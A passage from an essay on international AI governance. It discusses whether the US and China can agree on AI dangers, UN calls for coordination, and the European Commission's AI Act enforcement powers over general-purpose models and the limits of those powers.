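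Its reports could still help if they gave Washington and Beijing a common account of the dangers, since the case for a treaty depends on both governments believing in those dangers. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) says that world leaders at the United Nations called in September for pacing and coordination. He welcomed the calls but wanted practical solutions. No international body yet has the power to inspect AI chips or labs, and the leading states would have to agree to create one.

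The European Commission comes closest to combining distance from the race with real authority. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, examine a model, or order a company to restrict or withdraw it in the European Union. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales, or $1.2 billion for a lab that sells $40 billion a year. But Europe is partly in the race, because its governments want companies such as Mistral to catch up. It also depends on the United States for trade and defence, and Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American companies. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it can't stop a lab in California from training the model or using it there.
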